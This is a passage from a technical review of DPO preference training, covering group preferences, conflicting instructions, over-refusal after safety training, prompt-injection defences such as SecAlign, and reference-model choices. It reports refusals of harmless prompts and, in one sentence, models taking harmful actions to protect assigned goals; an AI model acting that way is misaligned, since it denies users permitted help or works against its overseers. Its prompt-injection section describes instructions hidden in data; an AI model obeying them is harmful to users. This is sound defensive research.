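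They tested the consensus method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated groups, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Its implicit rewards agreed with the true average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for plain DPO. But for each training pair they redrew the groups' labels until all three agreed, so the experiment avoided the data loss that makes the method impractical. They recommend instead training a reward model for each group, averaging the rewards, relabeling the dataset and then running ordinary DPO. This gives up some of DPO's simplicity and requires knowing who belongs to which group.

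*BA-DPO* (2026) uses a simpler method that trains one policy for everyone and adds a single number per annotator to account for a bias the developer specified in advance. This takes little extra computation, but it can only correct for differences the developer anticipated.

EM-DPO, the method of Chidambaram and colleagues, infers the groups during training and produces one policy for each. It starts with several copies of the model, one per group, and alternates between two steps. First, it estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each group, based on how well that group's copy predicts the annotator's choices. Then it trains every copy with DPO on all the data, weighting each annotator's labels by the probability that the annotator belongs to that copy's group.

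The team tested it on personality descriptions. They simulated three kinds of user, two of them exact opposites, and each user made a single choice. The table gives the percentage of test preferences that the best policy for each kind of user ranked correctly.

| Method | Personality 1 | Personality 2, opposite of 1 | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
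| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| Separate DPO models, personalities known | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Plain DPO worked well for the third personality but did little better than chance for the two that cancelled each other out. Training on three-way choices improved results for those two, as the theory predicts, but the results were still much worse than those of models trained with known personalities. A three-way choice also carries more information than a two-way one, which may account for some of the gain.

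On a more realistic task, the benefit is less clear. The team used opinion polls to simulate users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, and gave each user 32 questions with two choices each. EM-DPO was more accurate than plain DPO for Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% against 75.4%), but less accurate for Indonesia (71.5% against 73.2%) and Mexico (74.7% against 75.4%). It produced larger margins between chosen and rejected responses for all four countries. The scoring slightly favors EM-DPO because it uses the test data to pick the best of several policies for each country.

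A developer who can't tell which group a user belongs to still needs a single policy. Chidambaram and colleagues choose it by min-max regret, which means making the largest regret of any group as small as possible. A group's regret is the reward it loses by using the shared policy instead of its own, and training repeatedly shifts weight towards the groups with the most regret. The worst-off group's regret was 1.73 on the opinion data, compared with 3.18 under plain DPO, and 3.44 on the personality data, compared with 4.14. These figures rely on the implicit rewards of the policies that EM-DPO learned, so they leave out any group that it failed to find.

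## What happens when prompts make conflicting demands?

A prompt can make conflicting demands that no single response can fully meet, even if everyone judging the responses agrees. Someone may ask for an honest opinion of a poem they wrote for a dead parent, and the most candid answer won't be the kindest. Or a company may use a system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) to restrict its chatbot to cooking, and a user may ask about taxes.

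Near-identical prompts that need opposite answers cause a separate problem. A model should explain how to kill a Python program but refuse to explain how to kill a neighbour's dog. Each request is consistent on its own, but the model has to learn to tell them apart.

### What one pair leaves open

The DPO loss only compares responses to the same prompt, which is why log Z(x) cancels in the derivation.

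Suppose a labeller prefers a blunt response about the poem to a gentle one. The label is consistent with a rule that candour outranks kindness, a rule that it does so only when the user asks for honesty, or a preference for short responses. All three predict the same winner, so this pair doesn't train the policy to follow one over the others. Separate scores, like those Liu and Yan used for conflict pairs, can show that a trade-off took place, but not when it should go the other way.

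The network has to learn any rule about which demand takes priority by generalising across many pairs. If two rules fit the whole dataset equally well, the labels can't determine which one it learns.

### A toy model with two prompts

A small model shows how training on some prompts affects others. Suppose a policy can only comply or refuse. Each prompt has a feature c, which is 1 for a plainly harmless request and −1 for its harmful twin, and the log-odds of complying are

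$$\log\frac{P(\text{comply})}{P(\text{refuse})} = a + bc$$

Here a is the general tendency to comply and b is the sensitivity to harm. The log-odds of complying are a + b on the harmless prompt and a − b on the harmful one. Both a and b start at 0, and the reference model is equally likely to comply or refuse.

On a harmless pair, complying is the chosen response, so a gradient step raises a and b by the same amount, say 1. On a harmful pair, refusing is the chosen response, so the step lowers a by 1 and raises b by 1. Every pair starts with the same weight, so these changes add up.

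| Pairs in the data | Change in a | Change in b | The policy refuses a new prompt if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 harmless, 1 harmful | +2 | +4 | c is below −0.5 |
| 1 harmless, 1 harmful | 0 | +2 | c is below 0 |
| 1 harmless, 3 harmful | −2 | +4 | c is below 0.5 |
| 1 harmful only | −1 | +1 | c is below 1 |

With three harmless pairs for every harmful pair, a and b move in the ratio 1 to 2. The policy then helps with a request at −0.3, even though it resembles the harmful twin more than the harmless one. With the opposite imbalance, the policy refuses a request at 0.3. In both cases it ranks all its training pairs correctly, so accuracy on those pairs does not reveal these mistakes.

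Longer training reduces the bias, because the weight factor falls faster on the more common kind of pair. If training on the three-to-one data continues in small steps until the scaled margin on the harmful pair is 3, the line moves from −0.5 to −0.16, and it keeps approaching 0 after that. Consistent with this, *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) reports that over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, did not rise as safety training went on, and that the best balance usually came at the end. However, its clearest example is a modified method, W-DOOR, not plain DPO.

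The toy model leaves out a lot. Real requests differ in more than one respect, and a response can help with part of a request. The starting model usually already tends to refuse some requests, and a large network can memorise its training prompts without changing how it responds to others. The toy model also assumes that every pair moves the parameters equally far.

### Over-refusal after preference training

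Safety training with DPO can make a model refuse more harmless prompts. Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned a model to reason about safety policies, then trained it with DPO, with β at 0.1 and the fine-tuned model as the reference. The share of safe responses to harmful prompts from real conversations rose from 86.0% to 94.2%. But on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming words such as "kill", the share of harmless prompts the model answered fell from 91.8% to 80.7%.

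The choice of rejected responses made a large difference. The team had used a second model to plant bad beliefs, so that the rejected responses contained flawed reasoning. When they selected responses by ordinary sampling instead, safety reached 100%, but the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered fell as low as 51.8%.

The opposite error appears after training on general preferences. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) examines two versions of a model, one with ordinary web text and one with safety data in the last stage of pretraining. DPO on Chatbot Arena preferences lowered their refusal rates on harmful prompts by 9.1 and 6.8 percentage points. Refusal rates fell by only 1.6 and 1.0 points on AdvBench, a set of blatantly harmful requests, but by 15.5 and 11.7 points on XSTest's harmful prompts, which closely resemble harmless ones. The toy predicts this pattern if harmless requests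 dominate the data, because the prompts nearest the line change sides first. Likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response itself loses probability, could also explain some lost refusals.

Balanced training data doesn't guarantee a balanced result. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) took models that had already had supervised fine-tuning, trained them on 10,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful pairs, and tested them on 12,077 Arabic prompts.

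| Model | Harmless prompts refused, before and after DPO | Harmful prompts refused, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6%, 13.7% | 92.4%, 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.6%, 17.9% | 92.8%, 86.1% |
| ALLaM-7B | 16.5%, 16.3% | 92.3%, 88.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.0%, 31.3% | 92.8%, 96.2% |

Both refusal rates fell on three models and rose on Llama. In terms of the toy model, DPO mostly changed *a*, the general tendency to comply, although balanced data should have left it unchanged. Equal numbers of opposing pairs evidently don't have equal effects on a real network.

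In these runs, each harmless pair ranked a helpful answer above a refusal. Zbib and colleagues also tried harmless pairs with two helpful answers, so that the model could learn about refusing only from the harmful pairs. In that case, the toy model predicts refusals on almost all prompts. One Llama run refused 74.8% of harmless prompts, but another that differed only in the order of the data file refused 29.5%. With one run of each, the comparison mainly shows how fragile the training was.

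In a Hausa experiment, DPO reduced over-refusal, but it may have done so by undoing earlier fine-tuning rather than by teaching the model to better distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 safety examples, after which it refused 40.5% of 200 harmless prompts. DPO cut this to 11.0%, close to the original model's 9.6%. It also returned the quality of the model's Hausa to roughly its original, very low level.

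A direct test of the toy model would vary the ratio of harmless to harmful DPO pairs and hold everything else fixed. Zbib and colleagues varied the mix only in supervised fine-tuning. Raising the share of harmless examples from 70% to 95% cut ALLaM's refusal rate from 28.1% to 17.7% on harmless prompts and from 94.7% to 92.4% on harmful ones. Both changes are in the expected direction, but the team did not fully equalise the amount of training.

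### Can DPO teach which instruction wins?

The right way to resolve some conflicts depends on who wrote each instruction. In an instruction hierarchy, the system prompt outranks the user, and both outrank text that the model reads in documents, web pages or tool outputs. If a model ignores this order, an attacker can exploit it by hiding instructions in such text, which is called prompt injection. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reviews earlier tests and reports that performance drops sharply when instructions conflict, and that stating the order in the prompt helps little.

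DPO can teach part of this order, as Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues showed in *SecAlign* (2024). They took an instruction with accompanying data, such as a request to write a Python function that checks whether a number is prime, and added an unrelated instruction to the data, such as "Do dinosaurs exist?" The chosen response is the Python function, and the rejected response is "No, dinosaurs are extinct." Each is a good answer to its own instruction, so general quality can't explain why one is preferred.

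The rejected response matters because a language model has so many possible outputs that training it to imitate the chosen response has little effect on the probability of any particular bad one. StruQ, an earlier defence, used only this kind of imitation. On Llama-7B, it lowered the average log-probability of the rejected response to about −140, while SecAlign lowered it to about −300. The strongest attacks succeeded against Llama3-8B-Instruct 97% of the time without a defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the figures were 89%, 27% and 1%. SecAlign did not reduce either model's general usefulness as measured by AlpacaEval2, a test that uses GPT-4 as the judge.

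But the model learned a different rule from the one intended. SecAlign always put the inserted instruction at the end of the data, so the training pairs were consistent with both "ignore instructions in untrusted text" and "ignore the last instruction". *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference using AgentDojo, a test in which models use tools to complete tasks and the last instruction may be the user's own request. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct completed 59.8% of the tasks without a defence and 6.2% after SecAlign training. In one example, the user asked for a change to a rent payment, and a model trained with injections only at the end returned an empty response.

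The team then moved about half of the inserted instructions to the beginning of the data and replaced the old dataset's responses with the model's own. With both changes, the model completed 84.5% of the tasks, compared with 15.5% with either change alone. The rise above 59.8% is specific to this model, whose tool calls had often failed for other reasons. Injections on AgentDojo now succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7% without a defence. On another test, however, an attack whose wording was optimised against the model still succeeded 47.1% of the time.

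Swapping the roles of the instructions rules out shortcuts more thoroughly. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) wrote 99 text-processing instructions, such as swapping upper and lower case. They put one in the system message and another in the user message, each telling the model to process the other message. The chosen response carries out the system instruction on the user message, and the rejected response carries out the user instruction on the system message. Every pair has a counterpart with the two instructions swapped, so the policy can't succeed by favouring particular instructions.

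The team trained two models on 9,544 such pairs, with β at 0.1 and a frozen reference model. They measured conflict resistance, which is performance on a task with a conflicting instruction divided by performance without one. It rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it, on tests that included other languages, safety rules and tool outputs. Average performance on tasks without conflicts rose by 1.7 points for Qwen and fell by 1.1 for Gemma.

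This is the best evidence here that DPO pairs can teach a general priority. But the system message always comes before the user's, so the model may have learned to obey the earlier message rather than the system message. In a few cases, conflict resistance exceeded 100%, meaning the model did better with a conflicting instruction than without one. The team regards this as over-defence and recommends adding prompts without conflicts.

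Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, had included such prompts. They collected 1,850 system prompts from real chatbots and generated about five compatible and five conflicting user messages for each. In some of their DPO pairs, the rejected response answered the same user but followed a different system prompt. DPO did much better than supervised fine-tuning on several tests. On the easiest AgentDojo tasks, it cut the success rate of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 0.9% to 0%, but the share of user tasks completed under attack also fell, from 31.8% to 28.2%. Part of the gain may not come from learning which instructions take priority, because many chosen responses came from GPT-4o and the rejected ones from the much weaker Mistral 7B.

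### Conflicts without a fixed ranking

Candour and kindness have no such ranking, since the right balance depends on the situation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values. In one, a user who is about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph saying, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs. Twelve models from four companies differed markedly in the kind of answer they gave to more than 70,000 of the requests.

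The team traced some of this disagreement to the written rules behind the models. They checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, using Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, itself one of the five, as judges. All five models failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of those where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly. Some of the specification's principles contradicted each other, and any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that annotators and training algorithms have to resolve conflicts between principles.

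A priority learned on one kind of prompt may also not carry over to another. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compares ten models' priorities on abstract statements about values with their choices in concrete dilemmas. In the dilemmas, the models tended to give less priority to abstract values and more to practical and personal ones. On average, 7.8 of the ten models shifted in the same direction on a given value. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reviews similar work and also concludes that models' priorities depend on how researchers elicit them.

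There is little direct evidence about DPO on this question. These tests examine finished models whose developers combined several training methods, so they can't show whether DPO handles value conflicts worse than another method would.

### Supplying the missing rule

One reply is to train on contrasting prompts. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, use two instructions, x₁ and x₂, that differ in a few constraints, with a response to match each. Let M₁ be the scaled margin for the matching response over the other one on x₁, and M₂ the same quantity on x₂. Their loss simplifies to

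$$\ell_{\mathrm{IOPO}} = -\log\sigma(M_1 + M_2)$$

Each prompt's log Z(x) still cancels. In the toy model, M₁ is proportional to a + b and M₂ to b − a, so their sum depends only on b. Training then improves the distinction between the twins without changing the general tendency to comply. But it also can't repair a bad tendency, because a large margin on one prompt can make up for a wrong ranking on the other. Plain DPO on both pairs would keep correcting the wrong ranking. In the team's experiments on instructions with several constraints, IOPO did 2.2% better than DPO on their own test set and 2.8% better on other benchmarks.

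The prompts need to be closely related for contrasts between their responses to be useful. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a method that contrasts responses across all the prompts in a training batch, giving more weight to contrasts between prompts with similar meanings. Giving every contrast equal weight did slightly worse than DPO.

*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) instead edits the prompt to remove the conflict. Suppose one response satisfies constraints A, B, C and D, and another satisfies D, E and F. Choosing the first could teach the policy that E and F are undesirable. The method rewrites the prompt to ask for the opposite of E and F, so that the chosen response satisfies every constraint. This gives a cleaner label, but the pair no longer shows which constraints should take priority when they conflict.

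Another approach is to state in the prompt which principle should decide between the demands. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) introduces over 20,000 examples in which a written context determines which of two responses is better, and a different context reverses the preference. A model can't predict these labels without using the context. But the examples test preference prediction, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote them, so they don't show that a model trained with DPO would learn to apply a principle in its own responses.

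Training a model on reasons also seems to help. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained on explanations of why a request was harmful refused fewer harmless prompts than models trained on refusal statements. This result held for supervised fine-tuning on 256 to 2,048 examples. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) rewards models for working out which instruction has priority before they answer. Written principles still need interpretation, as the disagreement among the three judges of OpenAI's specification shows.

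A developer could also state the weight on each value in the prompt. DPO would then treat "candour 0.8, kindness 0.2" and "candour 0.2, kindness 0.8" as different prompts, so the same two responses could have opposite labels without contradiction. DPO's mathematics is unchanged, but the policy has to generalise to new weights as well as new requests. MODPO instead trains a separate model for each setting of the weights.

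The closest success with a DPO loss is in image generation, where Jang and colleagues stated which image had won on each dimension. For text, *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) describes training on the same scenario under two opposing stated preferences, but with an ordinary imitation loss. The weights would also have to suit each request, since the poet may want a different balance from an editor deciding whether to print the poem.

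## What does a frozen reference model do to learning, and should it be updated or removed?

DPO's target margin has two parts, the reward gap divided by β and the reference margin. The labels determine only the first part, while the reference margin comes from a model that finished training before DPO began. DPO includes the reference margin in the target whether or not that model ranked the two responses sensibly.

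Developers can weaken this dependence by lowering β, updating the reference model during training, choosing a better one, or removing it. Each option has some experimental support, but each also reduces the protection that a fixed reference provides.

### What the anchor protects

A preference dataset covers only a small part of what a language model can do. If two responses have the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio of their probabilities. It therefore keeps the reference model's grammar, knowledge and variety of wording wherever the preference labels don't favor a change.

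*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) removes this protection by replacing DPO's implicit reward with β log π(y|x), which leaves out the reference model. The resulting loss corresponds to maximising the reward plus β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r/β), as if the reference model had given every string of tokens the same probability. Almost all of those strings are gibberish, so only the reward still makes fluent text more likely.

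In practice, training starts from a fluent model and stops long before it reaches that optimum, but the effect is still visible. When Liu and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Mistral 7B this way, its responses became more than three times as long as before and twice as long as those of a DPO model. It scored 12.84 on AlpacaEval 2, while the DPO model scored 16.25. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 chooses the model's response over one of GPT-4's own, corrected for GPT-4's bias toward long answers.

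Lowering β weakens the reference model's influence on the policy but does not remove it. In the table, a pair counts as ranked correctly if the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

| β | Mistral 7B, score | Mistral 7B, pairs ranked correctly | Tulu 2 7B, score | Tulu 2 7B, pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
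| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | Output degenerated | 68.0% |

The developers of Zephyr and Tulu 2 had both set β to 0.1, which is well above the best value for either model here. But performance drops sharply just below the best value. Tulu 2 does best at 0.02 and falls below its starting score at 0.01. The share of correctly ranked pairs keeps rising as β decreases, even past the best value, so a model can fit the preference data better while its writing gets much worse.

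Part of the damage comes from large drops in the probabilities of a few tokens. At low β, the log-probability of some tokens fell by about 10 nats on average, which makes them about 22,000 times less likely. The end-of-response token fell the most, and responses grew longer. DPO constrains whole responses, so it does little to prevent extreme changes to single tokens.

### One β for every prompt

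The anchor hinders learning when the reference model strongly favours the worse response. For example, if the reference model gives the worse response a probability of 0.5 and the better one 0.001, the reference margin for the better response is ln(0.001/0.5), or −6.2 nats. Making the two equally likely requires the reward gap divided by β to be 6.2. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.62 is enough, which corresponds to 65% of people preferring the better response. The gap has to be 6.2 if β is 1, which corresponds to 99.8% preferring it.

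A low β lets the policy overcome a bad reference on that prompt, but the same β applies to every other prompt. Suppose that on a second prompt the reference model gives two responses equal probability, and 65% of people prefer the first. With β at 1, the optimal policy makes that response 1.9 times as likely as the other, in line with people's preferences. With β at 0.1, it makes that response about 500 times as likely, which exaggerates a mild preference.

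DPO's algebra allows β to vary between prompts, but setting it well for each prompt requires knowing where the reference model is unreliable. Some variants estimate this from the models. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) describes one such variant, AlphaDPO, which keeps the reference model but adapts the target margin using a blend of the reference model and the policy.

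The problem is worst for good behaviour that the reference model has almost lost. Cha and Cho (2025) point out in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* that developers often run DPO on a distilled model, a small model trained to imitate a larger one. Distillation preserves common behaviours and drops rare ones. If it cut the better response's probability in the example from 0.001 to 0.00001, annotators would have to prefer that response 75% of the time for DPO to make the two responses equally likely at β = 0.1, and almost always at β = 1. If the pairs come from the small model's own samples, they will also rarely include the lost behaviour.

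Cha and Cho recommend aligning the larger model first and distilling it afterwards. They compared the two orders using SmolLM2 models with 360 and 135 million parameters, and found that aligning first gave higher rewards and more consistent results over three runs. This supports their advice about the order of training, but it is weaker evidence about the reference model, because the distilled model was smaller and served as both the starting point for training and the reference. Starting from the distilled model and using the larger one as the reference would isolate the effect of the reference.

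### Premature satisfaction

A poor reference model also weakens learning during training. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a pair with a reference margin of −3, where training has raised the policy margin to −1 and β is 1. The policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability. But DPO's weight factor depends on the difference between the two margins, which is 2, so it has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.119, which they call premature satisfaction. If the reference margin were 0, the weight would be 0.731, about six times as large.

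The size of this effect depends on β. With β at 0.1, the weight in this example would be 0.45, barely below its starting value. However, margins for whole responses are often much larger than 3 nats. *sDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports an average reference margin of −38.6 on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, using a fine-tuned 10.7-billion-parameter model. On a pair with that margin, if β is 0.1, the weight falls to 0.02 by the time the policy assigns the two responses equal probability. With β at 0.01, it is still 0.40. This may be one reason why Liu and colleagues got better results from low values of β.

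A better reference model only partly solves the problem. Yuan and colleagues measured reference margins on UltraFeedback for three versions of Llama 3 8B. The strongest had already been trained on preferences with a loss that uses no reference model, and it still gave the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one in about 45% of pairs.

If 88% of people prefer the chosen response, the reward gap is 2. With β at 1 and a reference margin of −3, the optimal margin is then −3 + 2 = −1, which the policy in the example has already reached. That margin is right provided the reference model deserves that much trust. But most pairs have only one label, and for them the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The small gradient weight then only slows the correction, and training usually ends before the policy catches up.

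A margin can also be negative because the chosen response is longer, not because the reference model ranks quality poorly. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a longer response usually has a lower one, however good it is. Chosen responses tend to be longer than rejected ones, which pushes many reference margins below zero.

### What ranking accuracy showed in 2024

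*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* tested how often models give chosen responses a higher probability than rejected ones. On most common preference datasets, the accuracy of models such as Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B was below 60%. On one dataset with several labels per pair, Zephyr ranked 42% of pairs correctly, or 54% after dividing log-probabilities by length. A policy that optimised the DPO objective perfectly would have reached about 99% and 98% respectively at typical settings.

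The reference model explains much of the gap. The policy ranks a pair correctly only once its loss on that pair falls below −log σ(−β m_ref), where m_ref is the reference model's margin on the pair. The loss starts at 0.693. With β at 0.1, it has to fall below 0.474 if the reference margin is −5, and below 0.021 if it is −38.6. But training can lower the average loss just by widening margins on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

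Pythia 2.8B was trained with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Runs with GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B gave similar results.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the team did not propose ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In its experiments, ranking accuracy and the win rate (how often GPT-4 preferred the model's responses) rose together early in training. Once the parameters had moved far enough from the reference model, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The same happened when the team reduced the reference model's influence on the loss. Correcting more rankings is therefore worthwhile only if the model still writes well afterwards.

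### A one-line repair

Yuan and colleagues keep the reference model where it agrees with the label and ignore it where it disagrees:

$$\ell = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta - \max(0,\,m_{\mathrm{ref}}))\big)$$

If the reference margin is positive, the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. If it is negative, the loss replaces it with zero, so the weight stays above 0.5 until the policy ranks the pair correctly. The method is called HyPO, as is an unrelated method from 2024. The paper defines β as the inverse of the penalty's strength, but β enters the loss as it does in the original DPO, so a larger value still means a stronger penalty.

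With everything else the same, the fix raised Llama 3 8B's ranking accuracy from 55.9% to 60.4%. GPT-4 preferred responses from the model trained with the fix to those from the DPO model in 55.9% of comparisons. The fix did not increase training time.

The headline result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from a fuller version that also uses a reference model already trained on preferences and raises the target margin by 10 nats. On the two Llama 3 models, this version beat DPO by an average of 8.9 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2. The one-line change alone accounts for about 4.7 of those points, which makes it roughly level with SimPO, a method that uses no reference model.

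The repair also changes the optimum of the loss. Suppose people are evenly split on a pair with a reference margin of −3. Under DPO, the opposing labels cancel and the policy's margin stays at −3. The repaired loss uses a reference margin of 0 for labels that favour the less likely response, but still uses 3 for labels that favour the other. The opposing labels now balance at a policy margin of −1.5, whatever the value of β. The policy moves even though people have no overall preference, and the loss no longer matches the KL-penalised objective from which DPO was derived.

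Yuan and colleagues acknowledge another drawback. When a label is wrong and the reference model was right to disagree with it, the repair pushes the model harder toward the worse response. The repair could also favour long responses, since pairs with longer chosen responses are more likely to have negative reference margins. With the repair, Mistral 7B Instruct's win rate was 47.9% before correcting for length and 38.9% after, which suggests that it did favour long responses in that case.

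### A stronger reference, or several

DPO's derivation allows the reference model to differ from the model that training starts from. Liu and colleagues tried two stronger models as the reference, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and Llama 3 70B Instruct.

| Reference model | Score of Mistral 7B after DPO | Score of Tulu 2 7B after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own starting point | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
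| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 15.37 | 11.17 |

Each model did best with a reference from its own family, which for Tulu 2 is Llama because it is built on Llama 2. With those references, the best β was 1, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when the reference was the model's own starting point, so staying closer to the reference helps when the reference is better. Tulu 2 with the Mistral reference scored lower than it had before DPO, and its output degenerated when β was 0.1 or lower.

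Some of the improvement seems to come from copying the reference model. With β at 1, the target margin consists largely of the reference margin, so training teaches the policy to reproduce the reference model's margins. Mistral 7B rose to 20.25, close to the reference model's own score of 20.55. This is of little use to a developer who can already use the stronger reference model, unless the model being trained is smaller or has other advantages.

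Kim and colleagues also found that a model's strength is a poor guide to how well it works as a reference. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models and averaged each one's scores on four standard benchmarks. The models scored 70.1 and 69.7 with a reference of the same size that had already been through DPO, and 67.9 and 68.9 with a 70-billion-parameter reference. They warn that a borrowed reference may have been trained on the same preference data. When they measured a model on pairs it had already learned from, its average reference margin was +84, compared with −39 before that training. With such a reference, DPO trains the policy to widen margins that are already very large.

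If one reference model is unreliable, several might balance out each other's mistakes. Multiple-Reference Preference Optimization (MRPO) combines reference models π₁ to π_K, with weights α₁ to α_K, into a single one:

$$\tilde\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x) = \left(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{\pi_k(y|x)}\right)^{-1}$$

This is a weighted harmonic mean, so a low probability from any model with a sizeable weight keeps the combined value low. For example, if two equally weighted models assign probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001 to a response, the combined value is about 0.002.

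*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) introduces four new ways to choose the weights. Wu and Echarghaoui trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters against seven reference models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The new weightings beat the original one, which crashed on UltraFeedback. But for six of the seven references, ordinary DPO with that reference alone beat every mixture on a safety dataset and all but one mixture on UltraFeedback.

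Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the reference model is only a check on coherence, and that it hardly matters which model is used. This is hard to reconcile with the results for Tulu 2, where one choice of reference model gave the best results and another gave worse results than skipping DPO. The findings probably differ because the tests did. Wu and Echarghaoui measured how well a small model ranked stored pairs of responses after dividing log-probabilities by length, and a model can do well on that test and still write badly.

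### Removing the reference

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, introduced, is the best-known loss without a reference model:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big)$$

Here a_w is the policy's log-probability for the chosen response divided by the number of tokens in it, and a_l is the same for the rejected response. The chosen response has to lead by a target margin, γ. Meng and colleagues argue that this matches how a model generates text, since generation doesn't use a reference model. Good values of β are between 2 and 2.5, but the scale is different from DPO's because the log-probabilities are averaged over tokens. For a 200-token response, a β of 2 puts a weight of 0.01 on each nat of total log-probability.

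Dividing by length replaces the correction for length that the reference model provides in DPO. A long response has a low log-probability under both the policy and the reference model, so much of the effect of length cancels in their ratio. Without the reference model or the division, a long chosen response starts with a very negative margin and a weight factor near 1, so training strongly raises the probability of long responses. When Meng and colleagues left out the division, Mistral 7B produced long, repetitive text, and its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 21.5 to 11.9, below DPO's 15.1. Removing the reference model without dividing by length was therefore worse than keeping it.

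ORPO, another loss without a reference model, also trains the model to imitate the chosen response, which directly trains it to keep writing fluently. The loss raises the odds of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both odds calculated from average probabilities per token. In tests by Meng and colleagues, ORPO scored below DPO on all four models, by 12 points on Llama 3 8B Instruct.

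SimPO's policy stayed fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty for moving away from it. Meng and colleagues attribute this to low learning rates, varied training data and the general robustness of language models. They saw no collapse with well-chosen settings, but acknowledge that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its text gets worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO when training is aggressive.

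Removing the reference model saves time and memory, but less than it might seem. According to the guide, a second copy of a 70-billion-parameter model needs 70 to 140 gigabytes of memory. In tests by Meng and colleagues on an 8-billion-parameter model, SimPO cut running time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10%. They note that DPO can match the memory saving by running the reference model before training.

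### Letting the reference move

The remaining option is to keep a reference model but update it toward the policy during training. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski et al., 2024) proposes two ways to do this, both called Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO). A hard update replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy every few hundred steps. A soft update sets the reference model's parameters after every step to a weighted average of the policy's parameters, with weight α, and the old reference's, with weight 1 − α.

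A hard update resets the difference between the two margins to 0 and the weight factor to 0.5 on every pair, which temporarily removes premature satisfaction. Gorbatovski and colleagues also favor updating because the loss surface flattens as margins grow, so training can hardly reverse a decline in the probability of the chosen responses once it has begun. Resetting the reference restores the curvature. In a toy problem, it also kept probability from drifting to responses outside the data.

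With Pythia 6.9B, TR-DPO improved the win rate on Reddit summaries by 8.4% over DPO. With Llama 3 8B, the gain on general chat benchmarks was 9.5 percentage points. With Pythia 2.8B, a hard update every 512 steps gave a statistically significant gain on both datasets, and soft updates worked best with α between 0.5 and 0.6.

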